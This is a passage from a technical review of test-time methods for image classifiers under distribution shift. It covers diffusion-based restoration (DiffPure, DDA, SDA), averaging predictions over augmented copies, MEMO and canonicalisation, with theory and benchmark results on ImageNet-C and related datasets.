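where $\beta(t)$ is the rate of noising at time $t$, the average is over images from $P_t$, and $\nabla\log P_t(x)$ is the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises its log probability fastest. The right side is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Otherwise the gap shrinks for as long as the noising continues. The proof assumes smooth densities that fall off quickly for extreme values, and makes no assumption about the type of damage, so it covers fog as well as attacks.

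By the data-processing inequality, applying the same operation to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. Denoising and classification each apply the same operation to clean and perturbed images, so neither can increase the divergence left after noising. If it is tiny, restored images have nearly the same distribution for both kinds of input.

The theorem doesn't say how fast the gap closes, so you can't use it to determine how much noise a particular kind of damage needs. It also doesn't guarantee that a restored image keeps its label. It holds even if $P$ is photographs of lighthouses and $Q$ is photographs of water towers. In the extreme case of pure noise, an ideal diffusion model turns every input into a random source photograph. The gap is then zero, but with 1,000 equally common classes, the classifier's answer matches the original label for only about 1 in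 1,000 images.

Nie and colleagues have a second theorem about individual images. It limits the distance between the restored image $\hat{x}$ and the clean image $x$. In terms of $a$, the bound is

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \;\le\; \|x'-x\| + C_\delta\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a}} + \frac{C_s}{2}\log\frac{1}{a}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an image with $D$ colour values, $C_\delta$ is roughly $\sqrt{2D}$. The constant $C_s$ limits the size of the network's output, which the theorem assumes to be bounded.

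The last two terms grow with the noise, so Nie and colleagues argue for keeping the noise level low. The bound is a weak guarantee. It is never smaller than $\|x'-x\|$, the distance before restoration, so it can't show that restoration brings an image closer to the clean one. For DiffPure's ImageNet setting, where $a$ is about 0.79, the middle term alone is about 325. That allows a typical change of 0.73 in every colour value on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to replace the photograph with a completely different one.

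### How much noise an image can take

Neither theorem determines what happens to the label, so this has to be tested by experiment. Several groups have added noise to ordinary images, removed it with a diffusion model and checked what changed. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024), which averaged such tests over 100,000 ImageNet samples, found that the class changes suddenly at an intermediate noise level. Some lower-level features of the original remain after the change, as parts of an image of something else. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) used 344 starting images with 128 runs each, and put the transition at 60–70% of the full noising time. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, between 3% and 0.7% of the image's variance is left at that point.

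Accuracy starts to fall much sooner. On undamaged ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues measured 67.8% accuracy for ResNet-50 after restoration from 15% of the noising time, compared with about 76% for the same kind of network without restoration. This is probably because many ImageNet classes differ only in details, and small flaws in a restored image can mislead a classifier even where a person would see no change of subject.

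More noise can still be worth this loss if the damage is severe enough. On CIFAR-10, raising the noise level from 7.5% to 10% of the noising time lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0%, while accuracy under one type of attack rose from 77.4% to 81.4%. Across three types of attack, the best level ranged from 7.5% to 15%. Above that level, accuracy on attacked images fell too.

The right noise level also depends on what the classifier has to recognise. Nie and colleagues added noise to photographs of faces for 40% or 50% of the full noising time, then restored them. Going from 40% to 50% reduced an eyeglasses classifier's accuracy on clean images by 0.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. It reduced a smile classifier's accuracy by 2.2 points, presumably because a smile depends on finer detail.

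In practice, nobody knows in advance how badly each image is damaged. *Two Simple Principles for Diffusion-Based Test-Time Adaptation* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a test set that mixes clean images with lightly and heavily noisy ones. Ideally, restoration would leave the clean images alone and use more steps for the heavily noisy ones, but a method with a fixed noise level treats them all the same way.

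If an image already contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, its total noise variance after noising is $1-a+as^2$, but the network was trained to remove noise of variance $1-a$. With $s = 0.5$ and $a = 0.79$, the variance is 0.41 instead of 0.21, so much of the original noise may remain after restoration. With $a = 0.1$, the two variances nearly match, at 0.925 and 0.9, but this much noising also removes much of the image's content.

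### Why grain is easier to remove than fog

A simple model shows which kinds of damage restoration can remove. Suppose that some feature of an image, such as the brightness of the whole sky or the difference between two neighbouring pixels, follows a normal distribution with variance $v$ across source images. If damage shifts that feature in the input, the share of the shift that remains on average after ideal restoration is

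$$\frac{a\,v}{1-a+a\,v}$$

This follows from a one-dimensional example that Nie and colleagues solved exactly to check their software. In photographs, broad patterns of light and dark vary a lot from one image to the next, so they have a large $v$, while fine patterns usually have a small one. The table gives the share that remains for three illustrative values of $v$.

| Share of variance left, $a$ | Coarse feature ($v = 10$) | Medium feature ($v = 1$) | Fine feature ($v = 0.01$) |
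|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 90% | 8.3% |
| 0.79 | 97% | 79% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 10% | 0.1% |

At DiffPure's setting for ImageNet, restoration would remove more than 96% of a fine disturbance and less than 3% of a coarse one. Removing 90% of the coarse disturbance would require lowering $a$ to about 0.011, which would leave only about 1% of any medium-sized feature, including real ones.

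The formula applies equally to damage and content, so real fine detail disappears at the same rate as grain. The diffusion model then fills in new detail that fits the rest of the image. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) cites several studies that found that denoising produces coarse structure first and fine detail later. The new detail may not be accurate. When Gao and colleagues ran their method on an undamaged photograph of a peacock, the result contained details that were not in the original.

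Gao and colleagues' tests on damaged images fit the simple model fairly well. The diffusion model cleaned up local damage such as Gaussian noise and pixelation but failed to recover images with fog or snow. They suggest that the training photographs may include similar images, so the diffusion model treats fog as a normal part of a photograph. A foggy image would then be nearly as plausible as a clear one, making the left side of the earlier inequality small.

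A loss of contrast is even harder to reverse. It moves every feature towards its average, where values are most probable in the simple model. The low-contrast image is therefore more probable than the original, so the left side of the inequality is negative and no noise level satisfies it. Nie and colleagues report a related weakness in their method, which cannot defend against changes to an image's colours.

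Damage to fine detail can be hard to repair when it comes from blur. Restoration can remove added noise, but the model can only estimate detail that blur has destroyed. Song and colleagues found diffusion-based methods ineffective against blur.

### Forward passes and waiting time

Nie and colleagues used denoising steps one-thousandth as long as the full noising time. At one forward pass of the diffusion model per step, restoring an ImageNet photograph from 15% of that time takes 150 passes. Restoring a CIFAR-10 image from 10% takes 100, and restoring the face images took 400 or 500. The classifier then adds one pass. Steps a tenth as long would have raised the ImageNet count to 1,500, and in a check they barely changed accuracy under attack.

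The standard policy for averaging needs 30 passes per image, all through the classifier. The waiting times differ by more than these counts do. A chip with enough capacity can process all 30 copies at once, because each depends only on the original image. In restoration, the network can't predict the noise in $x_{149}$ until it has processed $x_{150}$, so the 150 passes must run one after another, however many chips are available.

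Extra chips raise throughput but don't shorten the wait for the first result. They can restore many images in parallel, or restore one image several times with different noise so that the classifier can average over the results.

Adding noise takes only one calculation because the sum of many small Gaussian disturbances is itself Gaussian. Denoising has no such formula, since every step depends on the network's output for that particular image. It is possible to estimate the clean image in one jump by solving the noising formula for $x_0$:

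$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of all the noise patterns that could be present. Its estimate of the clean image is therefore an average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noised one, which is blurry when the noise is heavy. Song and colleagues found this estimate too unreliable to guide the first half of denoising, and used it only in the second half. Faster samplers take fewer, larger steps, but the steps still have to run in sequence.

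## Benchmark experiments on averaging

On ordinary photographs, averaging predictions over altered copies of an image usually raises accuracy by about one percentage point. On shifted images, the effect depends on the type of shift. With the same ResNet-50, averaging lowers the error on paintings, cartoons and other renditions, but raises it on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage.

### Thirty and 128 copies of ordinary photographs

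In 2020, Shanmugam and colleagues measured the effect of averaging without any distribution shift. They used ImageNet and Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and four networks trained only on random crops and mirror images. They tested two test-time policies. One used the standard set of 30 crops, mirror images and zooms. The other used 128 copies of each image, made with eight on-off operations and twelve adjustable ones, such as shearing and brightness changes, each at ten strengths.

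The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the untouched image. "Learned" means a weighted average whose weights were fitted to labelled images.

| Dataset | Network | 30 copies, plain | 30 copies, learned | 128 copies, plain | 128 copies, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | +1.31 | +1.05 | +0.66 | +1.39 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | +2.79 | +3.13 | +1.34 | +1.51 |
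| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | +1.65 | +1.69 | +0.49 | +1.27 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | +1.13 | +0.97 | +0.34 | +0.83 |
| Flowers-102 | MobileNetV2 | +0.19 | +2.34 | +0.20 | +1.55 |
| Flowers-102 | InceptionV3 | +0.79 | +1.88 | +0.03 | +1.85 |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-18 | +0.43 | +1.24 | +0.27 | +0.58 |
| Flowers-102 | ResNet-50 | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.11 | +0.92 |

Plain averaging helped in all 16 cases, although several of the gains on Flowers-102 are no larger than the variation between random samples of the test set. On ImageNet, averaging 128 copies gave only 30% to 50% of the gain from 30 copies and took more than four times the computation. The variance formula predicts almost no benefit from the extra copies, but it assumes all copies are equally good. The networks had not been trained on many of the 128 alterations, so the added copies were probably worse on average. On CIFAR-100, a set of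 very small pictures in 100 classes, averaging 128 copies lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 73.4%.

These gains are net of many new errors. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels that the standard policy changed became wrong. If that share counts only switches between right and wrong labels, a net gain of 1.65 percentage points means that, per hundred images, averaging corrected nearly four wrong predictions and made about two correct predictions wrong.

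### Why averaging breaks correct predictions

Many of the changed predictions are for photographs with more than one defensible label, such as guacamole on a plate, a shade on a table lamp, or a piano beside a trombone. ImageNet accepts only one label for each image. Because crops favour small or off-centre objects, averaging corrects the prediction if the annotators chose such an object and makes it wrong if they chose the other one. Part of the measured effect therefore depends on labelling conventions and would change if the benchmark accepted several labels.

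Changing an image's scale causes other errors. A zoomed-in copy of an Egyptian cat photo shows mostly fur, which the network mistakes for a tabby's. ImageNet has many groups of animals that look this similar.

Flowers-102 has one flower per picture, yet the effect of averaging still differs by class. ResNet-50 is equally accurate on primulas and sword lilies, but averaging improves accuracy only on primulas. Shanmugam and colleagues point out that photographs of primulas are more alike in texture, scale and colour, and suggest that mirror images and crops can't cover the greater variety among sword lilies.

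### Learned weights

Copies that mislead the classifier should count for less in the average. Shanmugam and colleagues learned non-negative weights from labelled images by minimising log loss. One version has a single weight per alteration, and the other has a weight for every pair of alteration and class, so that crops can count for roses but not for bougainvilleas. They used a small held-out set to choose between the versions.

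The method selected class-specific weights for Flowers-102 and a single weight per alteration for ImageNet, probably because ImageNet's 1,000 classes had only about 25 labelled images each. On Flowers-102, the weights raised MobileNetV2's accuracy from 90.3% to 92.6%, above the 91.7% of a plain ResNet-50, which has nearly seven times as many parameters. On ImageNet with 30 copies, the weights made little difference, and plain averaging was slightly better for two of the four networks.

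Learned weights helped more with the 128-copy policy, which had more bad copies to exclude. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, only 37 of the 128 copies had a weight above zero. With the 30-copy policy, the learned weights for all four networks excluded the copies with 10% zoom, which is consistent with the errors involving scale.

The main obstacle to learning weights under distribution shift is the need for labelled data. Shanmugam and colleagues assume access to labelled images representative of the test images, and took theirs from the official test sets. Someone using a camera in fog for the first time has no such images, and weights learned in clear weather may favour the wrong augmented copies.

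### How MEMO works

Zhang and colleagues introduced MEMO in 2021 for a harder case, in which a single unlabelled image arrives and the classifier must respond at once. The name stands for "marginal entropy minimization with one test point". Unlike plain averaging, MEMO changes the classifier's weights:

1. Make K altered copies of the image. For ResNet-50, K is 64. The alterations come from AugMix, a program that blends several randomly distorted versions of a picture and leaves out distortions similar to those in ImageNet-C.
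2. Run the classifier on every copy and average the probabilities to get $\bar{p}_K$.
3. Compute the entropy of the average, $H(\bar{p}_K) = -\sum_y \bar{p}_K(y \mid x)\log \bar{p}_K(y \mid x)$.
4. Change all the classifier's weights by one gradient step that lowers this entropy.
5. Run the changed classifier on the original image and use its answer.

The method resets the classifier to its original weights before each image. When Zhang and colleagues let the weight changes accumulate across images, the classifier tended to give every image the same label with full confidence.

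Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the mean entropy of the individual predictions plus a term for their disagreement. Suppose the classifier assigns "lighthouse" a probability of 0.99 and "cliff" 0.01 on one copy, and the reverse on another. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, but their average is split evenly and has an entropy of 0.69, most of which comes from disagreement. Lowering the entropy of the average should make the classifier more confident and more consistent across copies.

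By default, MEMO also adjusts the batch-normalisation statistics in networks that have them, mixing 16 parts of the training statistics with one part computed from the test image. This adjustment needs no augmented copies and can be used alone, so it may account for part of MEMO's results.

### Plain averaging on shifted images

As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues averaged the predictions over the same AugMix copies without changing any weights. These runs are the most useful evidence on plain averaging under shift because they cover several kinds of shift with the same augmentation method. The table gives error rates in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives the mCE; lower is better for both. RVT*-small is a small vision transformer designed for robustness.

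| Test set | Classifier | Untouched image | Plain averaging | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (no shift) | ResNet-26 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-26 | 22.5 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| ImageNet-R | RVT*-small | 52.3 | 49.0 | 43.8 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| ImageNet-A | RVT*-small | 73.9 | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 69.9 |
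| ImageNet-C (mCE) | RVT*-small | 49.4 | 53.0 | 40.6 |

Averaging lowered the error on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A but raised the mCE on ImageNet-C. Two more ResNet-50 networks, trained with heavy augmentation, showed the same pattern, and their mCE rose from 53.6 to 55.2 and from 74.8 to 75.7. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the changes went in the same direction for all four classifiers.

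The ImageNet-A result for ResNet-50 is weak evidence that averaging helps. The network misclassified every image before averaging, so averaging could not make any correct predictions wrong. The other classifiers give a fairer test. Averaging reduced the error of ResNeXt-101, a larger network, from 90.0% to 83.2%. It reduced the error of a much stronger version, pretrained on billions of Instagram images, from 54.9% to 49.1%.

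Averaging also removed a smaller share of the errors on damaged images (about an eighth on CIFAR-10-C) than on clean ones (about a fifth on CIFAR-10). This fits the mathematics of averaging if damage adds errors that all copies share.

### Why averaging fails on ImageNet-C

Zhang and colleagues broke down the CIFAR-10-C results by corruption and severity, and this breakdown may help explain the ImageNet-C result. The table shows error rates in per cent for seven of the 15 corruption types at the lowest and highest severity.

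| Corruption | Severity 1, untouched | Severity 1, averaged | Severity 5, untouched | Severity 5, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 15.8 | 11.8 | 50.3 | 42.9 |
| JPEG compression | 16.4 | 12.5 | 28.3 | 21.7 |
| Fog | 9.7 | 7.4 | 28.0 | 23.3 |
| Defocus blur | 9.2 | 7.3 | 24.1 | 28.3 |
| Motion blur | 11.8 | 10.8 | 24.5 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 12.8 | 12.5 | 24.1 | 26.3 |
| Low contrast | 9.6 | 7.7 | 29.7 | 32.9 |

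At severity 1, averaging improved accuracy for every type of corruption. At severity 5, it still helped with noise, compression and even fog, so part of the error that fog causes varies between copies. But it lowered accuracy for low contrast and three kinds of blur.

This is likely because these four corruptions remove information. A heavily blurred picture has little detail left, and distorting it further can destroy what the classifier still relies on. The copies are then much harder to classify than the original, and averaging cannot compensate. The convexity bound allows this because it compares the average only with the copies.

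On ImageNet-C, the same problem probably affects more of the images. ResNet-50 gets well over half of them wrong, while the smaller network gets only 22.5% wrong on CIFAR-10-C. Telling 1,000 classes apart also takes finer detail than telling ten apart. Most images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are sharp, so they can lose some detail without harm. This explanation fits the figures but is untested. A run on ImageNet-C with milder alterations would be needed to separate the effect of averaging from that of AugMix. The loss for ResNet-50 is also modest, since 1.2 points of mCE are roughly one percentage point of error.

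### How much MEMO's gradient step adds

MEMO improved on predictions from the unmodified image in every row of the table, including ImageNet-C. For ResNet-50, however, most of that improvement came from the batch-normalisation adjustment, which alone lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Adding an entropy step on the single image, without copies, lowered it to 70.4, and the full method with 64 copies reached 69.9, so the copies contributed about half a point.

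The gradient step did much more for RVT*-small. Adjusting the statistics lowered its mCE only from 49.4 to 48.0, whereas MEMO lowered it to 40.6. To find out whether confidence or consistency mattered more, Zhang and colleagues minimised the entropy of each copy separately, so that the copies no longer had to agree. This gave an mCE of 41.2, almost as good as MEMO's, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the predictions on altered copies more confident.

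On ImageNet-A, plain averaging beat MEMO for four of the six classifiers. The clearest exception was the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images, where MEMO lowered the error to 43.2%, almost six points below plain averaging. Methods that learn from many test images do better on ImageNet-C, where ResNet-50 with Tent had an mCE of 54.4. On ImageNet-A, however, Tent raised the error of RVT*-small from 73.9% to 82.1%.

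### Vision-language models

The classifiers in these experiments are several years old, and later work often uses CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. Test-time prompt tuning adapts MEMO's objective to CLIP. According to the survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), the method makes randomly augmented copies of each image, keeps only those with confident predictions, and adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of the average prediction.

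Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, measured each of these stages separately on ImageNet-A, using 64 crops and mirror images. Choosing which copies to keep raised accuracy by 18.9 percentage points and the method of combining them raised it by 2.1, while the gradient step changed it by −0.03 points. Selection had the largest effect here because a crop may cover as little as 8% of the picture and miss the object completely.

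They also tried MEMO's gradient step in 54 configurations, and it didn't improve the averaged prediction in any of them. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' results from 2021, because they used other networks and MEMO takes its final answer from the original image. But it does cast doubt on whether the step improves averaging in general. Sukumar and Thayasiyam's analysis explains part of the failure. A copy whose prediction puts all its probability on one class contributes nothing to the gradient, so a filter that keeps the most confident copies selects those that affect the step least. They also constructed a case in which the step lowers the entropy of the average but makes the copies' predictions differ more.

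Confidence is a poor guide for choosing among copies in the cases where selection could help most. In 49% to 73% of the errors, the average was wrong even though at least one copy was classified correctly. On these images, a correct copy had higher confidence than an incorrect one only about half the time, no better than chance. Choosing copies by confidence gave 20.2% accuracy on them, compared with 17.2% for choosing at random and 84.0% for a selector that knew the labels. No real method can be expected to reach 84.0%, but the figure shows how many correct predictions averaging discards.

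A simple alternative is to favour copies that show more of the picture. Combining crop size with confidence raised mean accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%, and accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.3% to 78.7%. The comparison slightly favours the new rule, because Sukumar and Thayasiyam tuned it on labelled data but did not tune the baseline. They tested four shifted versions of ImageNet but not ImageNet-C, so their results don't show whether averaging still reduces CLIP's accuracy there.

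Averaging also works for models that generate text. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025) gave a 2.2-billion-parameter model eight altered versions of each image and question. At each step, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities over all eight versions and added the most probable token to a shared answer. The mean score over nine benchmarks rose from 43.8 to 47.9.

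Nearly half of the total gain across the nine benchmarks comes from two on which the unaided model scored zero, OCRVQA (+11.8) and GQA (+5.8). The same model scored 73.2 on TextVQA, which also asks questions about images, so the zeros probably reflect wrongly formatted answers more than an inability to interpret the images. On the other seven benchmarks, the mean gain was 2.7 points, ranging from −0.4 on TextVQA to +6.8 on image captioning. None of the nine is a controlled test of distribution shift.

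Averaging over generated variants of an image may also improve accuracy. Bai and colleagues created the variants with a diffusion model, and the accuracy of a larger vision-language model rose from 78.8% to 79.6% with two variants and to 81.1% with four. In their tests with small classifiers, further variants brought diminishing returns, as the variance formula predicts.

### Smaller sets of possible labels

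Accuracy counts only the top label, so it misses how averaging affects the other labels. In conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Engineers choose the threshold for including a label by testing on labelled images that were not used in training, so that the sets contain the correct label often enough. The aim is to keep the sets small without breaking the guarantee, because a set of five labels is more useful than a set of 40.

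In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) averaged predictions over altered copies of each image before building the prediction sets. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaging over 12 alterations with learned weights reduced the mean set size from 5.6 labels to 4.9 at the 95% coverage level, and from 37.8 to 31.2 at the 99% level. A plain average over a random crop and a mirror image did about as well, giving 4.9 and 31.7 labels at the same two levels.

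Averaging had corrected the top label for only 3% of the images whose label sets shrank. In most cases the correct label moved up from a low rank, for example from 200th to 100th, so the set could include it with fewer wrong labels. Averaging is therefore more useful than the accuracy gain suggests when a person will check a shortlist.

Under four types of corruption from ImageNet-C, averaging still produced smaller sets that contained the correct label at least as often. The guarantee does not hold for shifted images, because it requires test images that resemble those used to set the threshold. A set built to contain the correct label 95% of the time may contain it much less often on shifted images, with or without averaging.

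### Undoing a rotation before classification

If the shift is a rotation, averaging over many angles includes the upright view but also many unhelpful ones. Canonicalisation looks for the upright view and classifies only that. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) choose the transformation $g$ that minimises a score $S(gx)$, which measures how unusual the transformed image looks compared with the training data. Their best-performing scoring functions use the distance between the classifier's internal features for the image and those of stored training images.

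They tested it on SI-Score, a dataset of rotated ImageNet objects pasted onto various backgrounds. ResNet-50 classified 48.0% of these images correctly. Averaging over 16 rotations raised this to 54.9%, while canonicalisation with 17 candidate angles raised it to 60.7% with nearly the same number of forward passes. Using the classifier's own confidence to choose the copy gave only 48.3%, so confidence was a poor guide here, as it was with CLIP.

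Lindner and colleagues found that running the search on every image lowered accuracy on untransformed images well below that of the plain classifier. They added a gate that runs the search only when an image's score is above a threshold. This preserved most of the accuracy on untransformed images but left some rotated images uncorrected. Searching over rotation, scale and shear together took 60 evaluations per image, which they consider a possible obstacle to real-time use.

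Work on point clouds, which represent objects as sets of 3D points, shows the same trade-off. In *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), an unrestricted search reduced accuracy on correctly oriented objects from 84.7% to 70.2%. A penalty on large rotations kept the drop to within 0.3 percentage points, but it discouraged the large corrections that nearly upside-down objects need. The unrestricted search became the better choice somewhere between 60 and 90 degrees of rotation.

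A fixed rule can replace the search. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) describes tests in which a program rotated each point cloud to line up with the directions in which its points vary most. For every network and angle, accuracy on rotated objects was then within two percentage points of accuracy on unrotated objects treated the same way. Both the rule and the searches require knowing in advance which kind of transformation to undo, and rotating or rescaling an input cannot remove noise or fog.

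## Benchmark experiments on diffusion restoration

Diffusion restoration helps most when an older classifier is run on noisy images. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, DDA raises the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 18.7% to 29.7%, and two-thirds of that gain comes from the three noise types. Newer classifiers gain much less, and restoration makes some of them less accurate on fog.

### How DDA works

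DDA adds far more noise than DiffPure. It noises an image for half of the full noising time instead of 15%, which on the schedule of Ho and colleagues leaves about 8% of the variance instead of 79%. To keep the content from being lost, DDA uses the damaged input $x'$ to guide every denoising step:

1. The diffusion model takes an ordinary denoising step from $x_t$ to a proposal $\tilde{x}_{t-1}$.
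2. The program estimates the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0$, with the one-jump formula.
3. It shrinks both $\hat{x}_0$ and the input by a factor $D$ and enlarges them again. This low-pass filter, written $\phi_D$, keeps coarse structure and removes fine detail.
4. It shifts the proposal in the direction that makes the two filtered pictures more alike:

$$x_{t-1} = \tilde{x}_{t-1} - w\,\nabla_{x_t}\big\|\phi_D(x') - \phi_D(\hat{x}_0)\big\|$$

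$w$ sets the strength of the correction, and the default settings are $D = 4$ and $w = 6$. With $D = 4$, the filter keeps roughly the detail that a 64-pixel thumbnail of a 256-pixel-wide image would show. Grain mostly disappears at that size, so the guidance doesn't restore it, but fog remains visible and the guidance restores it along with the rest of the scene. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that guidance limits the method's performance on some corruptions.

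DDA makes its final prediction by averaging the classifier's probabilities for the original and restored images. Taking the more confident of the two predictions worked almost as well. Blending the two images into one before classification was less accurate, at 23.8% for ResNet-50 instead of 29.7%.

Gao and colleagues also tested the parts separately on three corruption types, without the final averaging step. For ConvNeXt-T on shot noise, accuracy was 21.0% with noising and unguided denoising, 26.9% with guided denoising from pure noise, and 57.3% with the full procedure. Guidance lowered accuracy in only one case, ResNet-50 on frosted-glass blur, from 13.9% to 12.0%.

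The default settings suit noise better than other kinds of damage. Raising $D$ to 8 increased ResNet-50's accuracy on elastic distortion from 32.3% to 41.6% and on frosted-glass blur from 12.0% to 19.7%, but lowered it on shot noise from 48.7% to 40.4%. Halving $w$ raised accuracy by nearly six points on both elastic distortion and frosted-glass blur, and lowered it by half a point on noise. Choosing the best setting therefore requires knowing what kind of damage to expect.

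### Smaller gains for better classifiers

The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruption types. The "restored only" column shows accuracy without averaging with the original image.

| Classifier | Clean images | No defence | Restored only | DDA | Gain from DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 18.7 | 28.4 | 29.7 | +11.0 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 33.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 | +6.9 |
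| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 44.2 | +4.9 |
| Swin-B | 83.4 | 40.5 | 38.6 | 44.5 | +4.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.9 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 49.4 | +3.8 |

The gain shrinks as classifier accuracy rises. This is partly because better classifiers have fewer errors to correct, but DDA also removes a smaller share of their errors (7% for ConvNeXt-B against 14% for ResNet-50). Versions of Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset gained 2.9 and 3.7 points.

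Of the three strongest networks in the table, two classify restored images less accurately than damaged ones, and the third classifies them no more accurately. Their whole gain from DDA comes from averaging the predictions for the damaged and restored images, because the errors in the two predictions differ. DDA is therefore partly a form of test-time augmentation with a single extra copy that takes a lot of compute to produce.

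Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Everything to the Synthetic*, extended the comparison to LLaVA 1.5, a language model that accepts images. They asked it to pick the right label from four options and fine-tuned it for this task on source images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 91.2% both without restoration and with DDA. DDA raised accuracy on the three noise types by about five points but lowered it on low-contrast images from 89.5% to 75.8%.

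### Gains by type of damage

The same researchers published DDA's accuracy for each corruption type. The next table groups their severity-5 figures for two classifiers, in per cent.

| Damage | ResNet-50, no defence | ResNet-50, DDA | Swin-B, no defence | Swin-B, DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 6.8 | 43.4 | 38.5 | 51.1 |
| Blur (4 types) | 13.8 | 16.1 | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| Snow, frost, fog, brightness | 28.0 | 29.0 | 56.4 | 50.3 |
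| Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | 23.4 | 33.8 | 39.6 | 47.7 |

Nearly all the improvement on blur comes from frosted-glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels and so resembles grain. Both networks' accuracy changed by less than one point on defocus, motion and zoom blur.

Fog is the worst case for DDA, which lowered Swin-B's accuracy on foggy images from 59.8% to 40.9%. Gao and colleagues describe DDA as free of catastrophic failures because the final average protects against bad restorations. That is fair for ResNet-50, which lost two points on fog, but Swin-B's 19-point loss can fairly be called catastrophic.

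Raman, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Down the Noise*, checked more directly whether restored images resemble clean ones. They trained a simple classifier to tell clean CIFAR-10 images from damaged ones and converted its error into a distance, which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. Restoration cut the distance from 1.17 to 0.42 for Gaussian noise but only from 0.95 to 0.92 for defocus blur, and the distance rose slightly for fog and low contrast. The simple model of coarse and fine features predicts this pattern.

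Which corruptions benefit from restoration also depends on the diffusion model. Guo and colleagues applied DDA to segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, and used FLUX schnell, a text-to-image model from Black Forest Labs, for the restoration. The overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 20.4% to 49.7% for motion blur and from 22.7% to 45.0% for defocus blur, but only from 9.8% to 16.6% for Gaussian noise. Restoration still hurt results on fog, where the overlap fell from 53.9% to 35.0%. A different generator may succeed with blur where the standard ImageNet model fails, though one experiment on a different task is weak evidence.

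### What restoration costs on clean images

Guo and colleagues ran DDA's restoration on undamaged ImageNet photographs and classified only the restored versions. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 65.1% for ConvNeXt-B and from 83.4% to 61.6% for Swin-B, although the restored photographs looked the same as the originals to a person. Averaging the predictions for the restored and original photographs should recover some of this loss.

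The accuracy lost through restoration itself explains much of the variation in results across classifiers and corruptions. Restoration helps only if the corruption lowers the classifier's accuracy more than restoration does. Fog lowers Swin-B's accuracy to 59.8%, so even if DDA removed all the fog, accuracy on the restored images would probably rise only to about 62%. Gaussian noise lowers Swin-B's accuracy to 39.1%, which leaves much more room for improvement. ResNet-50 loses so much accuracy on most corruptions that even a flawed restoration can help.

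Accuracy on clean images falls further as more noise is added. When Guo and colleagues used the full noising time, it fell to 41.5% for ConvNeXt-B and 38.5% for Swin-B. The model starts from pure noise at that setting, so accuracy would have been close to zero without guidance. These figures therefore also measure how much class information the thumbnail alone preserves.

### Training the classifier on restored images

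Guo and colleagues attribute the loss on clean images to small, regular differences between real and generated pictures, which people don't notice but networks do. Their method, synthetic-domain alignment (SDA), prepares the classifier for them in advance:

1. A second diffusion model, which accepts a class label, generates 50 pictures of every class.
2. DDA's diffusion model noises and denoises each of these pictures, just as it will later do with test images.
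3. The classifier trains on the results for 15 epochs (passes through the set).
4. At test time, the new classifier receives the restored image and the old one receives the original, and SDA adds their probabilities.

SDA changes the weights of one classifier once, before processing any test images. It scored 32.5% with ResNet-50, 47.0% with ConvNeXt-T and 51.9% with ConvNeXt-B, and it beat DDA by 2.5 to 2.9 points with all five classifiers. It also raised LLaVA's score from 91.2% to 93.6%.

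Two checks support the explanation. Leaving out step 2 reduced the gain to between 0.1 and 0.7 points, so training on generated images in general helps little. With one image per class instead of 50, ResNet-50 still reached 31.9%, which suggests that the classifier is mainly adapting to the appearance of restored images. But SDA closes only part of the gap. On clean images restored at the default noise level, the retrained ConvNeXt-B reached 70.6%, 13 points below its accuracy on the originals. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from detail that the noise destroyed.

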